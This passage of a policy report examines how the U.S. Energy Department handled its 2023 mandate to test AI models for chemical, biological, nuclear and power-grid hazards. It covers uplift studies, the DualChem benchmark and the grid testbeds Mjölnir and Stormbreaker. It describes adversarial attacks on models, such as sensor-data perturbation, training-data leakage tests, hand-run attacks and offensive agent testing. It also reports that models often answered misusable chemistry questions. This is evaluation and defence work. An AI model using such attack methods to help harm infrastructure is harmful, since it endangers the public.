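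Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction, explained the difference in FedScoop's interview *DHS official*. She said that chemical formulas and biological "recipes" are widely available on the internet, where AI models can pick them up, while nuclear research is often on closed or classified networks.

If a model works out a secret fact about a nuclear weapon, the answer is dangerous in itself, but when it repeats something from a microbiology textbook, testers need to know whether it helps a person do anything they couldn't have done with the textbook. In the Los Alamos study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write that governments can restrict access to bomb materials, whereas biological work uses common equipment and organisms found in nature. They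 consider practical skill one of the main barriers for a novice.

### The Homeland Security report

The order made DOE an adviser on Homeland Security's report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Homeland Security finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on June 21, according to MeriTalk. Homeland Security staff consulted DOE, AI companies, think tanks and model evaluators. Callahan's office concentrated on chemistry and biology because DOE was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats, which was still unfinished when she gave the interview.

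According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), Homeland Security concluded that AI makes it easier to carry out experiments to design new molecules, which raises the risk of an attack. But it found that some chemical and biological models of the time often failed or produced made-up results. It also identified defensive uses for AI, such as tracing an attack to its source or monitoring compliance with weapons treaties. Callahan compared the ChatGPT of early 2024 to an undergraduate biology student on the user's shoulder. She was more worried about the "digital to physical frontier", the point at which someone uses advice on a screen to make a substance in a laboratory, and estimated that this risk was three to five years away.

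The recommendation closest to DOE's duty was for the government to create standard sets of questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". Section 4.1(b) set no such thresholds. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* found it unclear what the recommendation would involve in practice, and the difficult part is deciding where to set the thresholds.

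Homeland Security also recommended that agencies agree on what to classify. Without common rules, one agency might publish a test that another would keep secret. It further recommended keeping some data on dangerous pathogens and toxins out of public databases that developers could use to train models, and teaching testers about specific threats if they passed a background check or obtained a clearance. These recommendations were not binding on DOE or any company.

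### What "uplift" measures

To measure uplift, the extra help that a model gives its users, researchers need two groups of people.

Suppose researchers give the same harmless task to 200 people who have never worked in a laboratory. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use an AI model. If 10 of the 100 people without AI finish the task and 25 of the 100 with AI do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The model has also made success two and a half times as likely.

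Both figures are useful. If 60 people finish without AI and 75 with it, the uplift is still 15 points, but the number of successes rises by only a quarter. An easy task can also hide a model's effect. If 95 of the 100 people without AI finish, even a perfect model can add only five points, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### The Los Alamos study

On July 10, 2024, sixteen days before DOE's testing plan was due, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would study whether AI helps people do real laboratory work. OpenAI (2024) noted that the 2023 order tasked DOE's laboratories with helping to evaluate frontier models, including their biological capabilities. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said the study would support that task. This is the clearest public case of a laboratory linking a particular hazard test to the order, although the White House did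 not mention it when it claimed success on July 26. Los Alamos funded the study through a programme for research that the laboratory chooses itself, and OpenAI supplied the models.

Earlier tests had found that GPT-4 gave "mild uplift" to people seeking information that could lead to a biological threat. But those people only had to write answers, and describing a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out. In the new study, experts and novices were to do safe, standard tasks, such as growing cells or inserting foreign genetic material into them, as stand-ins for more dangerous work. They would use GPT-4o, which could process video of them from a camera and respond in speech.

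For the published study, which was smaller, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology, and no experts. In early trials, volunteers found the video and voice distracting, and ChatGPT's instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers therefore switched to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that the volunteers consulted by text.

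The team randomly assigned five people to use o1 and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Each volunteer had about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin, and could try again after failing. The team then checked the samples for proinsulin.

| Result | With o1 and internet | With internet only | Chance of so large a gap if o1 made no difference |
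|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| Finished, and the sample contained proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

The percentages, calculated from the counts, show how often luck alone would put the o1 group at least that far ahead, given the total number of successes. Scientists usually want this chance to be below 5%, so the results are compatible with substantial uplift and also with none. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance and describe it as a pilot. Five months earlier, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), in Los Alamos National Laboratory's own newsletter, had stated more boldly that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

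The task was also too easy to reveal much, since most of the people without AI eventually finished it. An expert helped volunteers who got stuck. This was sensible for a pilot, but it makes it harder to tell how much o1 contributed. For later studies, the researchers suggest making the task harder by limiting the time or mislabelling some samples.

The researchers' laboratory observations were more useful than the scores. Some volunteers complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. The early trials with the red button suggested that AI advice was weakest on how to operate particular equipment. Romero-Severson and colleagues think developers might turn this into a guardrail by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory machines. That would probably hinder a careless attacker, but it would also frustrate many students.

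### Why the results go out of date

An uplift study measures one model, which developers soon replace. In the invented example, 25 of 100 people finished the task with AI. If the study takes a year to design, run and publish, a newer model may by then enable 60 of 100 to finish. The true uplift would be 50 points, but the published figure would be 15. The comparison group changes too, because people who use "only the internet" are no longer working without AI once search engines add AI-written answers.

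Los Alamos published its results 17 months after announcing the study and a year after o1 was released. That same month, OpenAI described an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 worked on making a gene-copying procedure more efficient over several rounds of real laboratory tests. The experiment did not measure help for novices, but it shows how much the field had advanced by the time the Los Alamos results appeared.

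A larger trial tested novices with models from mid-2025. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the models gave people no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks, though there were signs that they helped modestly with individual tasks. Active Site took this as some reassurance that the effect was not large. The trial is better evidence than the Los Alamos pilot, but it provides little evidence about the models of December 2026.

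In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt that the need for laboratory skill protects the public as much as these studies assume. They warn that safety assessments based on this assumption may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Making explosives is a poor guide to growing viruses, and one man's success does not show how many others failed. But the example does show a weakness in relying on volunteers' average results. Governments worry most about the rare person who keeps trying for months, and volunteers who get two attempts do not represent that person well.

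Romero-Severson and colleagues partly address this with a rule of thumb for study size. If a determined attacker would have only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they would put at least 100 people in the group with AI. Such a study would be expensive, and they accept that nobody can repeat one for every new model. They propose running a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, then turning the findings into automated tests that are quick to run on later models.

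### Faster tests, mostly outside DOE

In October 2026, Scale AI and Commerce's centre released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. It is quick to run, but it started from experts' questions rather than from watching people in a laboratory. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be open to misuse. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

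Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Its description of the benchmark as a way to study uplift is only partly right, because a score of 67% measures what a model knows. To estimate uplift, testers would also need to find out how well novices answer the same questions using only the internet, and whether the model's answers help them in a laboratory.

Livermore, Pacific Northwest and Sandia do not seem to have published a comparable chemical or biological evaluation of a commercial model in 2025 or 2026. They may have helped Commerce through the TRAINS taskforce, or done classified work. Unlike in the nuclear case, secrecy can't fully explain the lack of publications, because Los Alamos showed that a weapons laboratory can safely publish a biological study.

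### The classified tests that NSM-25 called for

Some chemical and biological tests need secrecy, for instance because they draw on intelligence about what a terrorist group has tried. Section 3.3(g) of the White House memorandum NSM-25 covers these tests. In their joint roadmap, DOE, Homeland Security and AISI had to consider which tests to run first and on what scale, how to protect the information, and how to keep the testing going.

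The required safeguards against mistaking the tests for weapons work matter more in chemical and biological testing than in nuclear testing, because the United States openly keeps nuclear weapons but has joined treaties that ban biological and chemical ones. A secret file of a model's ideas for a new pathogen could look like evidence of a violation, even if the testers only wanted to know whether the model could produce them. The memorandum left the choice of safeguards to the agencies. They could use harmless stand-ins like those at Los Alamos, but the test would be less realistic.

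DOE's own task was to set up a pilot project to provide experts and facilities "capable of conducting classified tests". Homeland Security would advise on whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results. These instructions were much weaker than the nuclear ones. DOE could have set up the pilot project without testing anything. It had no deadline for testing a particular model and did not have to send the president a yearly assessment of the results.

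Biden also wanted agencies to make biological attacks harder to carry out, even for an attacker with help from an AI model. By June 21, 2025, DOE and others were to support the use of supercomputers and AI for this purpose. This work was to include software to screen orders of synthetic DNA and check experiments that customers send to automated laboratories. Unlike model testing, such measures can work even if the attacker uses an untested model.

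### Did DOE deliver the roadmap and the pilot project?

There appears to be no public record of either the roadmap, due in May 2025, or the pilot project, due in July 2025. In October 2024 the Department of Energy named classified chemical and biological evaluations as a key focus of its agreement with the Department of Commerce, but that was a statement of intent.

The silence about the roadmap is weak evidence of inaction, because the agencies only had to share it with the president's national security adviser. The silence about the pilot project is somewhat stronger evidence, because DOE could have announced the project without revealing any tests, just as NNSA announced classified computers for other work.

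There are also hints that the government had not settled who would do the testing. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that DOE, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could evaluate AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government. The guide called the three NNSA laboratories "possible homes" for classified evaluations, which would be an odd description if a pilot project were already well known there.

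Homeland Security's role was also in doubt. After leaving government in 2025, Callahan argued in *The Hill* against dismantling the office that had produced the 2024 report. Without that office's specialists, the department would have found it harder to give DOE the threat information and advice that NSM-25 required.

The instructions lapsed when NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, whether or not anyone had carried them out. Horizon's list of DOE's tasks under the new memorandum includes high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security uses, but not chemical or biological testing, though the list may be incomplete. The test range might host such work, but its stated purpose seems closer to trying out AI that the government wants to use.

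Testing before release also remains voluntary for developers. In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center recommended that the government require biosecurity evaluations before companies deploy high-risk systems. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes authorizing a federal body, such as the Commerce Department's centre, to set the testing standards.

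## What was built for the power grid?

Executive Order 14110 required DOE's tools to cover threats including those to critical infrastructure and energy security, and the power grid falls under both. The grid is also the only listed area for which DOE has publicly named its own platforms for testing AI models. Lawrence Livermore developed two of these with CESER, the DOE office for threats to the energy supply. CESER announced both in 2026, more than a year after Trump rescinded the order.

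A "critical infrastructure hazard" can mean two things. An AI model might help someone attack the grid, for instance by finding a flaw in the software that controls a substation. Or an AI system that a utility relies on might fail, either by itself or because someone has manipulated it. Testers need different methods for these hazards, and usually different models. They would study the first by testing whether a powerful general-purpose model can help an attacker. For the second, they might check whether a utility's demand-forecasting program, which could not plan an attack, stays accurate when someone tampers with its data.

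Section 4.1(b) mainly concerned AI that could help attackers, though its wording might also cover an AI forecast so wrong that it causes a blackout. The yearly risk assessments under section 4.3(a) covered failures of AI used within the grid.

Both dangers involve operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as a utility's circuit breakers. An intruder in a utility's billing system, which is ordinary information technology, can steal data or send out wrong bills, but an intruder in the OT may be able to cut off power or damage equipment that takes months to replace. Utilities keep OT running for decades and can't easily switch it off to install a security update, so old flaws tend to remain.

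### The 2024 assessment

On April 29, 2024, CESER released a summary of its first assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure, which it wrote with support from Livermore and help from energy companies. The Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) describes the assessment as work under the 2023 order. CESER identified ten broad uses of AI and thought they could improve nearly every aspect of the sector, including security and reliability. It also identified four kinds of risk.

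The first risk was unintentional failure. For example, a model that has learned from mild winters might badly underestimate demand in a record freeze. The second was an adversarial attack on the AI, in which someone feeds it misleading data or tries to extract private information from it. The third was hostile use of AI against the energy system. The fourth was compromise of the AI software supply chain, in which an attacker tampers with a component before the utility installs it. In one such attack, OpenAI had a near miss in April 2026 after attackers infected a popular open-source library, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

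In its wider announcement the same day, the Department of Energy used a simpler division into unintentional failure, intentional compromise and malicious use. Intentional compromise presumably covers both attacks on a working AI system and tampering with its components. Only malicious use closely matches section 4.1(b).

CESER did not report testing any models for the assessment. It planned to hold listening sessions with the energy industry that summer and to publish an update by the end of 2024. It also wanted to examine whether public data about energy sites could help an attacker who used AI to sift through it. This concern was sensible because a model can quickly combine maps, permits and equipment lists that would take a person weeks to collect.

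### Mjölnir

CESER and Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed on April 14, 2026, to test AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. The Department of Energy lists the intended users as electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, AI companies, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". The department has not explained what makes an organization qualified.

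Users upload a model and run a set of adversarial tests on it. According to DOE, the tests show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive or proprietary data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has already got in. DOE's description doesn't explain how the tests work. Users can watch the effects of an attack, measure how vulnerable the model is, and compare it with other models on the same tests.

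Testers with a complete copy of a model can look for weaknesses much more thoroughly than testers who can only send it questions over the internet, so a good result from uploading a model to Mjölnir should be more reliable than one from outside testing. But a utility that rents its AI from a vendor may not have a copy to upload, and would need the vendor's cooperation. The vendor might hesitate to put a valuable product on someone else's computer, and DOE's announcement does not describe how Mjölnir protects the models it receives.

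The testing is also voluntary. CESER has not announced a passing score, and its description of the testing includes no requirement that vendors tell customers about a bad score.

### One test from upload to score

DOE has not published a worked example, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a utility wants software that reads sensor data from its transformers and warns when one is about to fail. Two vendors offer models, and the utility uploads both, along with 1,000 past cases whose outcomes it knows.

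The utility first runs the models on the untouched data. Model A is right in 96% of cases and model B in 92%, so A looks better. The utility then runs an attack that changes the sensor readings, too slightly for an engineer to notice, to push each model towards a wrong answer. Model A's accuracy falls to 60% and model B's to 85%. Model B is therefore more robust by 25 percentage points, the kind of margin that DOE says Mjölnir can show.

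Model B may be the better one for the utility to buy, even if attacks are very rare, because attackers would probably tamper with the readings on the day when a missed warning does the most damage. If they instead tampered with a random share of the readings, model A would give more right answers overall as long as that share stayed below about 14%, and most utilities would expect far less tampering than that.

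The utility could test for leaks in a similar way. A tester takes some records from a model's training data and an equal number that the model has never seen, then uses the model's responses to guess which records were in the training data. Guessing at random would be right half the time. If the tester is right 75% of the time, the model is leaking information about its training data, which may include details of where the utility's equipment is weak.

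The utility might test how a model handles missing data by cutting off a fifth of the sensors. A good model would keep working or warn that it no longer had enough data, rather than present unreliable results as certain.

These scores apply only to the attacks that testers tried. A model that withstands ten known attacks may fail against the next one, so Livermore will have to keep adding attacks to prevent old scores from giving false reassurance.

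### Stormbreaker

Mjölnir's tests suit a model that takes in data and produces a forecast or a warning. Language models and agents are harder to score. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps by itself, such as reading an alarm log and then checking a device. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) lists five factors besides the model that affect an agent's performance: the system's standing instructions, the user's prompt, guidance on particular skills, the available tools, and the environment in which the agent works.

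CESER and Livermore developed Stormbreaker, which they announced on July 16, 2026, to extend Mjölnir to language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. It is designed to let users vary an agent's tools and instructions as well as its model. An ordinary benchmark ranks models fairly by giving them the same fixed set of tasks, but an operator whose agent has different tools and instructions may get very different results. CESER does not describe Stormbreaker's test environments, but they are presumably simulations or laboratory equipment, because no utility would test an unreliable agent on a working grid.

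In one of Stormbreaker's two methods, which CESER calls "configuration transfer", users change one or more of the factors and measure the effect. For example, if an agent finds a faulty device in a simulated substation in 8 of 20 attempts, and in 17 of 20 after it receives the wiring plan, the operator learns that most of the improvement probably comes from the plan, which a ranking of models would not have shown.

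Testing every combination of the six factors, with three versions of each, would take 729 configurations, or 14,580 runs at 20 attempts each. Changing one factor at a time from a starting configuration would take 13 configurations and 260 runs, but it can miss factors that matter only in combination, such as a tool that is useless until the instructions explain it.

The other method, "limit discovery", makes a scenario harder until the model fails. A tester might hide the faulty device among five others, then 20, then 100. The result is the level of difficulty at which the model fails, not a percentage score. The test also stays useful for longer, because testers can keep raising the difficulty as models improve. This suits the 2023 order's requirement for tests that could cope with near-term extrapolations of AI's capabilities better than a fixed list of questions would. The method works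 only if the simulation gets harder in the same way that real life does. For example, an agent may easily handle a hundred identical devices but fail on one unusual 30-year-old controller.

CESER says operators can use Stormbreaker to learn how well AI supports defensive tasks and how well it could serve "offensive or adversarial contexts". Because it can test offensive uses, Stormbreaker is the closest public match to section 4.1(b) for the power grid. It is also more specific than the National Security Agency's measurements of models' general cyber capabilities, because skill at breaking into an office network does not guarantee knowledge of how a substation works.

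The same score means different things for attack and defence. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts would be too unreliable to defend a control room, but an attacker who could make five independent attempts with it would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The first failure might set off an alarm, so a good test of attack ability would also record how often the defenders noticed.

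Offensive testing is risky because a record of which tools and instructions turn an ordinary model into a good attacker would be very useful to a real attacker. CESER invites organizations to email it about demonstrations or collaboration, but it has not published rules on who may run offensive tests or see the results.

### What have the tests found?

DOE does not appear to have published any scores from Mjölnir or Stormbreaker, or the number of models users have tested. Both are new, and a utility would have good reason to keep its weaknesses secret. But DOE could probably publish the scores of freely available models on defensive tasks without helping anyone attack a particular company.

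CESER has published figures for other AI projects. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) reports that C2E2, which uses language models to watch for intruders on the grid, detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy and cuts a data-preparation task from two months to a few hours. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the number of test attacks and false alarms.

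In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* described four projects that CESER had funded. Three aim to detect or respond to attacks. The fourth, STAISYS, will put AI into emulated energy systems, in which software imitates real equipment, and simulate attacks on the AI. Sandia plans to measure the uncertainty in the results. CESER does not mention doing so in its accounts of Mjölnir and Stormbreaker. Measuring uncertainty matters because small tests are noisy. Suppose one version of an agent succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts and another in 15 of 20. Even if the two were equally good, luck would put the second at least that far ahead about one time in four.

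### Oak Ridge's centre and Lantern

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research works on AI security in general, and the power grid is one of several places where its findings could be useful. The laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the center's task as understanding, evaluating and hardening AI systems against adversarial threats. The center's partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA.

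Its Lantern tool helps a person attack a model by hand to find its weaknesses. According to *Lantern*, published by CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, the tool is for deep-learning models, which can make wrong predictions when someone manipulates their input. The user chooses settings for an attack, sees how it affects the model, adjusts the settings and tries again. This lets people use their knowledge of the subject. For example, a grid engineer would recognize that certain sensor readings are physically impossible, and could concentrate on changes that control room operators might believe.

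Assessing models by hand is slow. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* reports that the centre's director, Edmon Begoli, said an assessment can take people "months and months", while an agency may need to deploy a model within a month. His team was then preparing Photon, Oak Ridge's supercomputer-based tool, to speed up assessments. Trump's Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, spoke at the same event as Begoli, so Photon came out after the 2023 order had ended and cannot have been among the tools that the White House praised in July 2024.

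The centre is older than the order, though the order may have brought it more attention or money. Ballard's *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research* (2023) covered its launch on September 27, 2023, about a month before Biden signed the order. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research to study AI's impacts* describes the centre as an expansion of a long-standing research initiative.

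### Do the grid testbeds descend from the order?

No public document appears to connect Mjölnir or Stormbreaker with section 4.1(b). The table shows the main dates.

| Date | Event | Connection with the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | CESER and Livermore publish their risk assessment | DOE names the order as the reason |
| January 2025 | Trump rescinds the order | |
| June 2025 | CESER asks Congress to fund work including "a dedicated AI testbed" | None stated |
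| July 2025 | Trump publishes his AI Action Plan | |
| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | |
| February 2026 | CESER plans to "expand the AI testbed" | None stated |
| April 2026 | CESER and Livermore launch Mjölnir | None stated; CESER credits the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission |
| July 2026 | CESER announces Stormbreaker | None stated |

The Mjölnir project predates both of Trump's policies, the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, though they may have helped it along. CESER presented the testbed as advancing the Genesis Mission, but it already appears in the office's budget request, the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), which came a month before the Action Plan and five months before the Genesis Mission began. By the time of the Department of Energy's *Strategic Plan* (2026),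 CESER was describing the testbed as something that existed and needed to grow.

The best evidence that the order could have started this work is the 2024 assessment, which the same office and laboratory wrote. In a September 2024 slide presentation, the Department of Energy (2024) listed the assessment among its work to implement the order. The risks it identified also reappear in AI-FORTS, the CESER programme that includes the testbeds. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the programme into protecting the grid from AI-enabled attacks, using AI to defend it, and securing the AI systems that utilities use. The first and last correspond to the two dangers that "critical infrastructure hazard" covers.

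The budget contains a weaker hint that some of the groundwork for the testbed may date from before the rescission. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $33.5 million of AI work at CESER in fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024 while Biden was still president, and describes AI-FORTS as continuing such investments. But the figure covers all of the office's AI work, and DOE could have applied the new programme's name to older projects afterwards.

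There are also good reasons to doubt the connection. The next steps that CESER published from its assessment in April 2024 did not include a testbed. The assessment was done under section 4.3(a), so even if it led to Mjölnir, the testbed would stem from a different paragraph of the order than the one that required testbeds. The Department of Energy web page that the White House cited as evidence of the order's testbeds is mainly about computer hardware, and mentions energy systems testbeds only as separate facilities.

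A simpler explanation is that CESER already tested energy equipment for security flaws, through a programme named CyTRICS, and would sooner or later have wanted to test the AI that utilities install too. It was also paying for red-teaming of grid AI in another project. In that project, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, says it attacks AI models that are supposed to protect groups of small power sources. CESER's statutory role let it do all this without an AI order.

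The lack of any mention of Biden's order in 2026 is weak evidence that the order played no part, because an office under Trump had no reason to credit a policy he had revoked. But there is also little evidence that it did play a part. Mjölnir tests whether grid AI is secure, which is useful but only loosely related to what section 4.1(b) required, and it would probably have existed without the order. Stormbreaker does part of the job that Biden gave DOE, since it can test how well a language model could attack a power system. However, CESER announced it nearly two years after the deadline for DOE's plan, and nobody has shown that it was connected to the plan.

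## What did the January 2025 rescission end?

On January 20, 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Most of the new order is a list of 78 revoked orders and memoranda, with one line for Executive Order 14110 and others for orders on subjects such as offshore drilling, COVID-19 testing and private prisons. Its introduction criticises diversity programmes and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI.

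President Trump later gave a reason for the rescission in a December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he described the revoked policy as his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". That complaint fits the rules that made companies report on their models, but not section 4.1(b), which assigned work to DOE and required nothing of any company.

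### What rescission does

The rescission ended the Secretary of Energy's duty to plan and build tests for the six hazards and to consult others about them. DOE could still do all of this, because its powers come from statutes, and Executive Order 14148 includes the standard clause that the order doesn't impair such powers.

DOE also kept its contracts and machines. NNSA's pilot with Anthropic was due to run until February 2025, so it was apparently still going on when Trump revoked the order. The pilot rested on an arrangement between NNSA and the company, and NNSA's staff needed no new permission to keep questioning Claude the day after the revocation. Argonne also still had its experimental processors.

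DOE's loss was less visible. A laboratory manager might have enough money for either a test of models' chemical knowledge or a model that designs better batteries. Under the 2023 order, the manager had a good reason to choose the test, because the president had asked for it and officials in Washington might check on its progress. After the rescission, the manager could drop the test without defying anyone. Such a decision can take a year to show, and it looks like an ordinary budget choice from outside.

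The rescission also ended the rule that DOE's tools were "solely" for guarding against the listed threats. There is no public evidence that NNSA has since used its hazard tests to improve American weapons, though it openly uses AI to speed up weapons work.

Trump reported the revocation to Congress on March 17, 2025, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He cited the national emergency laws that Biden had used for the part of the order about foreign customers of American cloud companies, but DOE's testing duty did not depend on those laws.

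### Did the reviews stop anything at DOE?

Revoking an order doesn't undo what agencies have already done under it, so Trump also ordered reviews of that work. In Executive Order 14148, he told the heads of the White House's domestic policy and economic councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate".

Three days later, Trump ordered a second review, this one only of actions taken under the 2023 AI order. In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he directed his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to identify any actions that might conflict with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose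 to do so. Until those changes were final, they had to offer any exemptions the existing rules allowed.

Trump named only two documents that needed revision, both of them White House budget office guidance on how agencies use and buy AI. He named nothing at DOE, set no date for finishing the rest of the review, and did not require the three advisers to publish their findings.

DOE does not appear to have announced that it suspended or revised anything because of either review. It had finished much of its work under the order by January 2025, including the report on AI and the grid, so there was little to suspend. Suspending the hazard tests would also have been odd, since companies took part voluntarily. NNSA kept working with Anthropic, and the two announced their nuclear classifier seven months after the rescission. DOE could still have cancelled something without public notice, because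 the public has never seen a list of what the advisers reviewed.

### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also gave the same three advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Its introduction, in a copy reposted by Chiang, ends with the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who by then held the three posts. The plan is therefore the best public clue to what the reviewers thought of the testing work they inherited.

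The Trump administration evidently did not want to abolish federal AI testing. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, counts more than 90 federal policy actions in the administration's plan, several of which concern testing. The plan recommends that DOE and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds where researchers can pilot AI systems in secure, realistic settings and bring them to market. It also names DOE as one of the leaders of a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems, and as one of the agencies that should develop the science of evaluating models. It gives the lead on national security risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

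DOE could ignore these recommendations more easily than an order. They also use "testbed" in a different sense from section 4.1(b). The plan's examples of where testbeds would be useful include farming, transport and health care. In a farming testbed, researchers might check whether an AI system spots crop disease early enough to save a harvest. That test would not show whether the system would help someone spread the disease.

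### The instruction that Trump left in place

Executive Order 14148 also required the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden issued and recommend within 45 days which ones Trump should rescind. One of them was NSM-25, which required DOE to test frontier models for nuclear and radiological danger. The 45 days ended on March 6, 2025, but Trump left NSM-25 in force for another 15 months.

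The rescission changed little on paper for nuclear testing, because NNSA still had a presidential instruction that was more detailed than section 4.1(b). It mattered more for the grid, since NSM-25 contained no replacement for DOE's duty to build tests for energy security and critical infrastructure. The table shows when each part of the duty lost its presidential backing, as far as can be determined from public documents.

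| Hazard in section 4.1(b) | Before January 20, 2025 | Until June 5, 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2023 order and NSM-25 | NSM-25 | No public instruction |
| Nonproliferation | 2023 order, and probably NSM-25 | Probably NSM-25 | No public instruction |
| Chemical and biological | 2023 order and NSM-25 | NSM-25, for classified tests | No public instruction |
| Critical infrastructure and energy security | 2023 order | No specific instruction to DOE | No public instruction |

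Oddly, the hazards that lost their instruction first are the ones for which DOE later named its tools.

### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump gave the Secretary of Energy a much larger AI task in Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The order requires DOE to build an American Science and Security Platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. Scientists would use it to train models, have them suggest experiments, and in some cases have machines run the experiments. The Department of Energy (2025) said it aimed to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

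Biden and Trump both gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days and made the work depend on available money. Biden's deadline was for at least a plan, while Trump wanted DOE to try to show the Genesis Mission platform working on at least one scientific problem by August 21, 2026. Trump also asked for a yearly report on the platform's capabilities, users, discoveries and partnerships, whereas section 4.1(b) of Biden's order required no report.

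None of the topics for that report covers dangerous outputs, and the Genesis order does not require DOE to test models for hazards. The order's safeguards are mainly about access. DOE has to vet users, protect the computers, and follow the rules on classified information and exports.

The priority subjects in Trump's Genesis order include biotechnology and nuclear energy, so DOE may itself build models with the kind of knowledge that section 4.1(b) was about. If a laboratory trained a model on virus genomes and connected it to robots that can run experiments, the order would require DOE to check who is using the system, but not to test whether the model could design a more dangerous virus. DOE could run that test under its own authority, and other biosecurity rules might require something similar.

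NNSA (2025) responded within a week, on December 1, by asking AI companies, cloud providers, universities and think tanks for ideas on running AI on classified systems, preparing data, improving models and setting up partnerships. It wanted to use AI to develop nuclear weapons faster and to strengthen nonproliferation work. The four areas it listed did not include testing outside companies' models for danger. That is modest evidence about NNSA's priorities, since it already had people doing such tests and may not have needed ideas for them.

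### June 2026: cyber testing goes elsewhere

Trump signed two documents on AI and security in the first week of June 2026. In Executive Order 14409, of June 2, he gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main say in deciding which models have advanced cyber abilities. The order was an important step for the White House itself, but CAISI had announced agreements to test frontier models before release a month earlier. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks those agreements when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing.

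The agencies had until August 1 to set up the classified benchmarking process, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. By the end of that month, NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). NSA can't require companies to give it access, because the White House order rules out using the process as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

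In this order, Trump took no existing work away from DOE, but he gave other agencies new work, some of it close to DOE's field. He told Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to help operators of critical infrastructure, including "local utilities", get security tools and, where appropriate, the most capable models. CESER does similar work for the energy sector. The order lets the lead agencies work with others "as appropriate", so they could bring in DOE, for instance to judge whether a model that is good at hacking could also damage a substation.

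### What NSPM-11 replaced

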